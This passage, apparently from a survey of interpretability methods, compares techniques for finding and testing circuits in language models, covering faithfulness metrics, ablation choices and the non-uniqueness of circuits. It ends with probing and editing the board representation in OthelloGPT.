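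Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on indirect object sentences from 30 templates, using the same type of GPU for all runs. Each circuit left out 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges.

| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence from the model, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | 0.92 |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
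| Learned edge mask | 46 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so the first two methods did worse than chance at this size. The mask's running time hardly grows because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps.

They also applied the mask to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 Small, on logic problems such as "(not False) and False". A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges got 79% of the problems right, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding the circuit took 32 GPUs, and the researchers interpreted only a small region of it. Even a circuit that omits 99.97% of the edges can be too large for a person to understand.

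### Results on MIB's circuit track

MIB's other track compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues measured how far the circuit's logit difference was from the full model's at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They averaged this distance over that range to get a score, where 0 is a perfect match. The track included exact patching of each edge separately, but not ACDC's sequential pruning. Dashes mark combinations that needed too much compute to run.

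| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
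| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients over the inputs does best on average. Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the gradient methods only approximate it. The researchers suggest that this is because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of cutting many edges together.

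*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) complicates this ranking. It compared integrated gradients with ACDC on circuits of the same size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the integrated-gradients circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. The paper and MIB use different tasks and measures, but how MIB averages its scores probably explains part of the contrast. Circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges account for only 5% of an MIB score, and circuits with more than half the edges account for 50%. A method can therefore score well on MIB even if it is bad at finding the small circuits that people hope to interpret.

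### Circuits made of features

A single head or MLP block may do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit can include the right block without showing which part of its work matters. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as the nodes instead. An autoencoder does not reproduce an activation exactly, so they add the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ to the weighted sum of feature directions:

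$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Both the features and the errors become nodes, so the model's output stays the same when nothing is cut. Scoring works the same way as for edges, with the feature's strength in place of $e$. For subject-verb agreement, such a circuit can separate a feature for plural nouns from one that marks the end of a clause, even if the same block produces both.

Transcoders go further by replacing the MLP block's computation. An autoencoder re-expresses a block's output, while a transcoder predicts that output from the block's input. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders in 2025 to build attribution graphs, each of which describes one model output on one prompt. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. To build a graph, they:

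1. run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which layer normalisation rescales the stream;
2. replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features, and add an error term at every layer and position to make up the difference from the real MLP output;
3. hold the attention patterns, rescaling factors and error terms fixed, which makes each feature's effect on the input of a later feature linear;
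4. compute the weight of every edge and prune the weak ones.

The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the linear paths between them. The edge weights into a feature add up to its total input, apart from a constant, whereas ordinary patching effects do not.

This convenience depends on holding attention patterns fixed. An attribution graph can therefore show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word. In the indirect object circuit, the central step is a change in attention. The S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, so a graph with fixed attention would show "Mary" reaching the output but not why "John" didn't.

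Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what they affect but not what causes them. If much of the influence on an answer passes through error terms, that part of the computation is unexplained. The transcoder may also compute the same output as the MLP block in a different way, so researchers have to confirm the important edges by intervening on the original model.

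### Searching for a hypothesised variable

Michael Lepori and colleagues introduced circuit probing in 2023. As with a probe, the analyst first names an intermediate variable that the model might compute. For example, a network trained to calculate $a^2 - b^2$ might compute $a^2$ and $b^2$ as intermediate variables, or it might compute $a + b$ and $a - b$ and multiply them. The method then searches the model's weights for a circuit that computes the named variable.

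The analyst then picks a block and trains a mask that switches individual weights on or off without changing their values. Training rewards masks that make the block's output similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different for inputs with different values. It also penalises every weight the mask keeps. If a small set of weights produces this pattern on new inputs, the analyst removes those weights from the full model and checks whether the behaviour fails.

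An ordinary probe shows that a block's output contains $a + b$, whereas circuit probing looks for the weights that produce it. But circuit probing selects those weights because they fit the hypothesis, so it might assemble a set that the model does not rely on. Removing the weights tests whether the model relies on them.

### What the analyst fixes in advance

The analyst chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts, a metric and the units of the graph before any of these searches begins. Some graphs treat a head as one node, while Wang and colleagues gave it a separate node at each position. The corrupted prompts also help define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one turns the indirect object task into a choice between the correct name and a random name. The threshold determines the size of the circuit. In ACDC, a higher $\tau$ gives fewer edges and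 a worse match to the model.

The choice of prompts can matter more than it seems to. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing only the wording, the number of items or the kind of name. They used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested each circuit on the other variants. The table gives some of their results for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every edge cut.

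| Circuit found on | Tested on "Mary and John … John gave" | Tested on "John and Mary … John gave" | Tested on "Person X and Person Y" | Tested on three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John gave" | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| "John and Mary … John gave" | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| "Person X and Person Y" | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three names | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

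Reversing the order of the first two names makes a large difference. On "John and Mary" sentences, the circuit found on "Mary and John" sentences scores 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on "John and Mary" sentences.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across all tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Replacing names with letters caused failures in both directions in all three models, but circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in every case, so a change of prompt does not always change the circuit.

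When each variant's circuit fails on the other variant, Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. But some of the differences between circuits may come from the search. On sentences with three names, the circuit found on "John and Mary" scores 0.68 in the table, while the circuit found on those sentences scores only 0.56, so the search evidently missed useful edges. Their allowance for chance also covers only the choice of test prompts, not how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search on new prompts from the same template.

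Mixing the prompts does not solve the problem, because a single circuit that works on a varied set of prompts may be several mechanisms added together. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of addition and a task about which object is in which box, and found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

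One remedy is to score the edges for each prompt separately, group prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit for each group. This grouping cleanly separated prompts from different tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method can therefore suggest that a model uses more than one mechanism for a task, but it can't yet establish how many.

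## Testing a circuit

A circuit search returns a set of edges whether or not the model relies on them. Wang and colleagues judged their indirect object circuit by three criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality), and most later work uses some version of these. But researchers measure the criteria differently, so the same circuit can pass one version and fail another.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

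Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, and let $F(C)$ be the same quantity when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated. Faithfulness is the share that the circuit recovers:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

Suppose the logit for "Mary" is on average 3.0 higher than the logit for "John" in the full model, and 2.4 higher in the circuit (these numbers are invented). The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. A common variant first subtracts the score of the model with everything ablated from both scores. If that score is 0.5, faithfulness becomes (2.4 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 76%.

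The ideal faithfulness is 1, but a circuit can score above it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence, and 0.07 for a circuit in a Gemma model that handles another. Adding features moved the score towards 1 overall, but a larger circuit was sometimes less faithful than a smaller one.

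An average can also hide errors. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, faithfulness is 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. KL divergence would reveal this because it compares their output distributions on each prompt.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same part $K$ from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should respond alike, so

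$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. For example, a circuit without the backup name movers can be faithful as long as the name movers are present. Once the name movers are removed from both, the full model still works and the circuit doesn't. The difficulty is the number of possible parts. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only search or sample them.

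An easier test is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task. This test is weaker because it would not reveal that the circuit leaves out the backup heads. Those heads depend on heads in the circuit to find the right name, so they would also fail when the circuit is removed.

Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For each component $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

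$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

should be large. Without $K$, the test would reject the backup heads, since removing one of them changes little while the name movers are working. Many later studies simply report the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps.

### How the ablation changes the score

All of these formulas leave open how to ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

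- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths;
- what to put in place of the original values;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but scored it by ablating whole heads.

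To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the clean activations inside the circuit. These tests are not equivalent because, in the second, the restored components also send clean information along edges that are not in the circuit, so the rest of the model also contributes to the output.

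Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, because the replacement values affect what the circuit has to supply. Replacements from similar sentences still carry the information those sentences share, so the circuit only has to supply what varies, such as the choice of name. When the replacements are zeros, the circuit has to supply the shared information too.

A circuit's score can depend heavily on what replaces the activations outside it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits for subject-verb agreement in five Pythia models, using activations from corrupted prompts as replacements. With those replacements, the circuits kept on average 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy. With zeros, the same circuits chose correctly between "is" and "are" 33% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A low score with zeros may therefore mean only that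 the circuit lacks general support from the rest of the model, and a high score with corrupted activations doesn't show that the circuit could work alone.

### Scoring sources or edges

Another choice is whether to keep only the edges the search selected. In edge-level scoring, every other edge carries a corrupted value. In source-level scoring, a component with at least one selected outgoing edge sends its normal output along all of its outgoing edges. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the search selected one of them, source-level scoring keeps all 200.

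*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect on a copying task. The model receives a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. The study ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge pruning method, on words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and on a mixture of all four. Three runs per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

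The comparison of scoring methods used only the edges that all five conditions shared. Depending on the model, this shared core was 12% to 62% accurate when scored by edges and 51% to 99% accurate when scored by sources. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. Scoring by sources can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. These figures come from a stripped-down core, though, and a circuit that already scores well by edges can gain less from being scored by sources.

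It can also make a circuit seem smaller than it is. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to convert benchmark circuits originally scored by component into sets of edges. One circuit with 30 listed edges needed 587 to reproduce its original output.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Once the researcher has settled these choices, the more faithful of two circuits of the same size should be the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful circuit at least reproduces the model's answers better.

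They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they replaced the activations along edges outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including when the model was wrong. For a task about completing years, they counted valid answers instead. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

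In the first experiment, which involved no search, Geng and colleagues took known circuits for 14 tasks and swapped some of their edges or heads for others, keeping the size constant. Four of the tasks came from trained language models and ten from small models built to contain a known circuit. When the faithfulness score and the measure of task performance both used activations from other prompts as replacements, 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks were misranked, meaning that the circuit with the better score was worse at the task. When the faithfulness score used zeros instead, the rate for the task about years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 points worse at the task.

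They then ran each of four automated methods 30 times per task and compared the resulting circuits. The table gives the results for the four language-model tasks, again with activations from other prompts.

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
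| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small here. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a single answer changes the result by a third of a point on most of these tasks, so some of the reversals may be chance. The two measures can also disagree because KL divergence covers the whole output distribution and the second measure covers only the top answer. However, using logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar rates (16.4% and 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL on the same pairs). In 144 comparisons, across all the replacement types, all three scores favoured a circuit that was at least 5 points worse.

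Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation. The components inside a circuit still run, but the ablation replaces some of their inputs, which may affect one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on new prompts. They then restored the full model's normal signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of edges whose restoration put the two circuits in the right order, on new prompts as well. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the components' missing inputs, typically 17 edges into a single component, was enough.

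This is good evidence that the replaced inputs can determine which circuit scores better, but it doesn't provide a better way to score circuits. The search tried up to 50 sets of edges for each pair and needed only one to succeed, so a similar search might also reverse some correct rankings. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism behind them.

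### Statistical tests and random baselines

A faithfulness of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what an ideal circuit or a random one would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed three tests of whether a circuit is ideal.

1. **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the hypothesis is $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < \epsilon$ for a small tolerance $\epsilon$.
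2. **Independence.** When the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should reveal nothing about how well the full model does on it.
3. **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges.

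They applied the tests to six published circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits hard-coded into a model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating earlier text (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. It ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails completely. A pass means only that the test found no violation, and a test with fewer prompts is less likely to find one. The minimality failures are more useful in practice. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges hardly changed how well they matched the model.

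The opposite test compares a circuit with random circuits in the same model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 copying circuits beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This test is easy to pass, because random edges need not form a path from the input to the output.

A more demanding baseline is the random-weight control already used for probes, which here means repeating the whole search on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes running the same method on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and computing

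$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T$ is the score of the explanation found in the trained network, $T_b$ is the score of the one found in random network $b$, and $\#$ is the number of random networks that scored at least as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In the paper's demonstration of the test, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For circuits, the researcher also needs a score that makes sense for a network that can't do the task. A faithfulness ratio would be meaningless for a random network, because it would involve dividing by a logit difference close to zero.

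If a circuit scores higher than random circuits, the search has found edges that matter more than most. If it also scores higher than circuits found in random networks, its score depends on something the model learned. Neither result rules out other circuits that would also pass.

### Why two pathways defeat faithfulness

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that faithfulness can fail to identify a unique circuit, even in a tiny network with unlimited data. The network's input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy $X$ and pass the copy to an OR gate like the one in the discussion of patching, so the output always equals $X$.

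There are four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. Ablating a component sets it to 0. The first three circuits all output $X$, so they are perfectly faithful. The empty circuit makes mistakes because it always outputs 0.

Choosing the smallest faithful circuit can't decide between A and B, because each alone is equally small. Swapping A and B also leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats them alike, such as size or simplicity, can choose between them. Requiring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse by excluding the one circuit that contains both pathways.

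Intervening on one component at a time does distinguish the candidate circuits. If a circuit that leaves out B is correct, changing B should not affect the output. The table shows the expected output under each circuit.

| | Normal run | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| A only | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
| B only | $X$ | $X$ | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

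When B is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input is, but the circuit with only A still predicts $X$. It is therefore wrong whenever $X$ is 0, which happens with probability $1 - p$ if $X$ is 1 with probability $p$. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when A is set to 1. Only the circuit with both components predicts the network's output correctly in every case, so the explanation is now identifiable.

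Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also expose the missing pathway. Removing A from the full network leaves B, which still produces the right output, but removing A from a circuit that contains only A leaves nothing to produce it.

Adding interventions to a test can only shrink the set of circuits that pass it perfectly. The researcher in this example knows which components to change, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right interventions in a large network as an open problem, because the redundant pathways may differ from prompt to prompt.

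The ambiguity also arises outside contrived examples. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated every valid explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises their results, reporting that a single network could have several circuits that made no errors, and that each circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network, several matched. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

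### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2 by searching for alternative circuits. They trained a mask over the edges, as in edge pruning, and replaced the missing edges with zeros. After finding one circuit for indirect objects, they repeated the search with a penalty on every edge in the first circuit.

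The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model was right only about 46% of the time. By the usual standards, both circuits are therefore faithful, small and complete. Eight other benchmark tasks gave similar pairs, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

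Chen and colleagues argue that a task has no single mechanism, only many equally valid ones. The two circuits do show that a faithful, sparse set of edges need not be unique. But the few edges they share seem to matter a great deal. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model fails. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the many other edges in the model interfere when the first circuit is gone.

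The circuits also share more edges than the roughly 46 expected for two random sets of these sizes. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly share none. Circuits reduced to an 11-edge intersection were still over 90% accurate.

Chen and colleagues reduced this core further, to three edges that alone reach 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This is strange because 10.7 is one of the heads that normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. With nothing coming into its queries and keys, the head may attend equally to every word. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. If so, the three edges solve the task by a shortcut that depends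 on the ablation, since in the full model the head's queries and keys direct its attention.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no accurate circuit for the whole task. They did find accurate circuits when they searched separately on sentences where the right answer is always the first name and sentences where it is always the second. They take this as evidence that the core isn't essential. However, each of these circuits may be solving an easier task, because it could succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated.

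How much the circuits vary also depends on the search criterion. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original edge-pruning method. When they required a circuit only to produce the right name, the least similar pair of indirect object circuits overlapped by 6%. When they required it to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. As in the two-pathway example, a stricter criterion leaves fewer candidates, but here several remained.

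### Different edges, same work

Two lists of edges can differ and still describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits for rare and common words. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by only 37%, but two runs on different words from the same band overlapped by only 38%. Nearly all of the difference between bands therefore came from rerunning the search, so the low overlap is not evidence that the model copies rare words differently.

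The study then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band specifically. It added them to the core shared by all five conditions and measured accuracy on every band. Accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the band where the search had found the edges, so these edges helped with copying in general. The original band's small advantage disappeared when the study used zeros as replacements, but the zeros also left the larger models close to chance.

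The circuits also had a fairly stable core. In the largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered 99% of the accuracy that this stricter core had lost, in every model above 70 million parameters. The looser core included most of the previous-token and induction heads described earlier, which are known to do copying. So the model seems to have one copying mechanism with many interchangeable connections, and each run of ACDC selects a different subset of them.

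Results like these could also mean that the tests are too crude to detect a real difference. To check, the study trained small transformers to follow two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used mainly attention heads for copying and mainly MLP blocks for the memorised table. The same procedure found this difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and were interchangeable. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and their accuracy fell from 99.9% on their own rule to 58% on the other.

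This control makes the results on word frequency much more convincing, but the two rules were unusually easy to separate. Mechanisms in a large language model might share most of their components and differ in subtler ways. The procedure also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so it could fail to distinguish two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions. Circuits for the same task may also not always be interchangeable. Rai and colleagues ran similar transfer tests on differently worded prompts, and some of their circuits failed.

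### What "the circuit for X" can mean

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test is a set of edges sufficient to produce a behaviour on particular prompts when everything else is replaced in a particular way. The phrase "the circuit for indirect objects" usually suggests the stronger claim that the model has only one such set and the search has found it. The results from GPT-2 and Pythia are evidence against this claim at the level of individual edges.

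A claim about a shared mechanism is easier to defend. For copying, the evidence supports saying that previous-token heads pass information to induction heads, even though no single list of edges is the right one. To make such a claim, a researcher has to show which parts recur across searches and show that circuits from different searches can replace one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends using edge-level scoring, running at least three searches on fresh data (five for models with a billion or more parameters), and keeping the edges that most searches select.

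If several circuits remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them as a set. In the two-pathway network, a researcher who had measured only faithfulness should report that either component is sufficient, not that the computation is located in A. The paper also points out that an experiment can measure the effect of changing one component, but several mechanisms could produce the same effect. This applies to patching as well.

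## Three capabilities examined with both methods

Researchers have sometimes both trained probes on a model's activations and intervened on those activations, so the two methods can be compared directly. The results largely agree for a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, but they often disagree for language models that write rhyming couplets and for an image model that counts shapes.

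### The board in an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a new disc and an older disc of the same colour enclose a line of the opponent's discs, the enclosed discs change colour. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of legal moves, each written as a square such as "A4". They never showed it a board or told it the rules. They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games to memorise but simpler rules than chess.

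The released model predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions, according to Garg. It could do this by tracking the board or by relying on statistical patterns in the move lists. The board is a good target for probes because the moves determine it, so the researcher knows the correct label for every square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were 76% to 79% accurate and nonlinear ones 88% to 98%, so they concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer on.

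The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $p$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move if $m = cp$ equals 1. Suppose the model stores $m$ along one direction. The colour is $c = mp$, so a high value of $m$ means "black" on black's turns and "white" on white's turns. A linear probe gives $m$ the same weight on every turn, so it can't recover the colour, even if the model also stores $p$. A nonlinear probe can recover it by combining $m$ and $p$.

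The relative labels probably suit the model because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs". The linear probes scored low on black and white because the researchers had trained them to predict a variable that the model does not store linearly, not because the board was missing or stored in a complicated form.

In October 2026, Garg rescored both versions against a baseline classifier that is given who placed each disc and how long ago, but does not compute which discs changed colour. Always guessing the most common label would score 0.46.

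| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.892 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The linear probe for black and white falls below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks colour changes. The floor's use of a nonlinear classifier does not fully explain this, since a linear classifier with the same information still reaches 0.76. With the relative labels, the linear probe closes 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original studies, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

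### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses this board, Kenneth Li and colleagues changed the activations during a run until their probes detected a slightly different position. As the forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* describes, the model then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg achieved a similar effect by adding a probe's direction to the activations:

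$$h' = h + \gamma\, w$$

Here $w$ is the direction for a statement such as "C3 is mine" and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria that fit these results. Under these criteria, a world model is learned if a simple function can extract the state of the world from the activations but no comparable function can extract it from the input. It is causal if that state predicts some aspect of the output. Garg's floor is close to a test of the first criterion, and editing the board tests the second.

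In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang had found that deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the property decodable. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked for a second copy of the board by deleting the two directions that separate the three labels for a square and training a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they consider random. So the model seems to have only one linear copy of the board at the layer they tested, although the test can't rule out a nonlinear one.

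In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether a model's representation of the board depends on the game's rules. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move changes the colour of only the two outermost enclosed discs, and in another it deletes the enclosed discs. They trained a separate board probe for each game, then used one game's probe to edit the model's representation of the board in the other game. This worked nearly as well as the matching probe, so the models appear to represent both boards in largely the same way.

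The result also shows that an edit can work even if its direction is somewhat wrong. For the variant that deletes discs, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once, so the experiment does not show at which layer the model uses the board. According to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a transformer may need edits at several layers because it can read from and write to the same representation more than once.

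### How the model uses the board

The probes and edits locate a variable but do not show which components turn the board into a list of legal moves. Singh and colleagues looked for these components among the MLP neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activity. For example, a neuron might be active when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the square after that holds one of the player's own. That pattern makes the empty square a legal move.

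In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues then set the neurons for one such pattern to zero and compared positions where that pattern made a square legal with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the square lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the first group of positions and 0.76% of the second. It lost more than 90% in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second.

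The neurons therefore contribute to the rules their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the positions where they should have been necessary, the square kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

*MetaOthello* examined where a model uses its estimate of which game it is seeing. The model learned ordinary Othello and a variant that flips only the outermost discs. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the model has to estimate which game is being played. A probe could read this estimate with about 90% accuracy in layers 5 to 8 (counting from 1). Chawla and colleagues added a direction for the variant at each layer in turn and found that it changed the predicted moves substantially only at layer 5. It had little effect at layers 6 to 8, even though the probe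 could read the estimate there, presumably because layer 5 had already used it.

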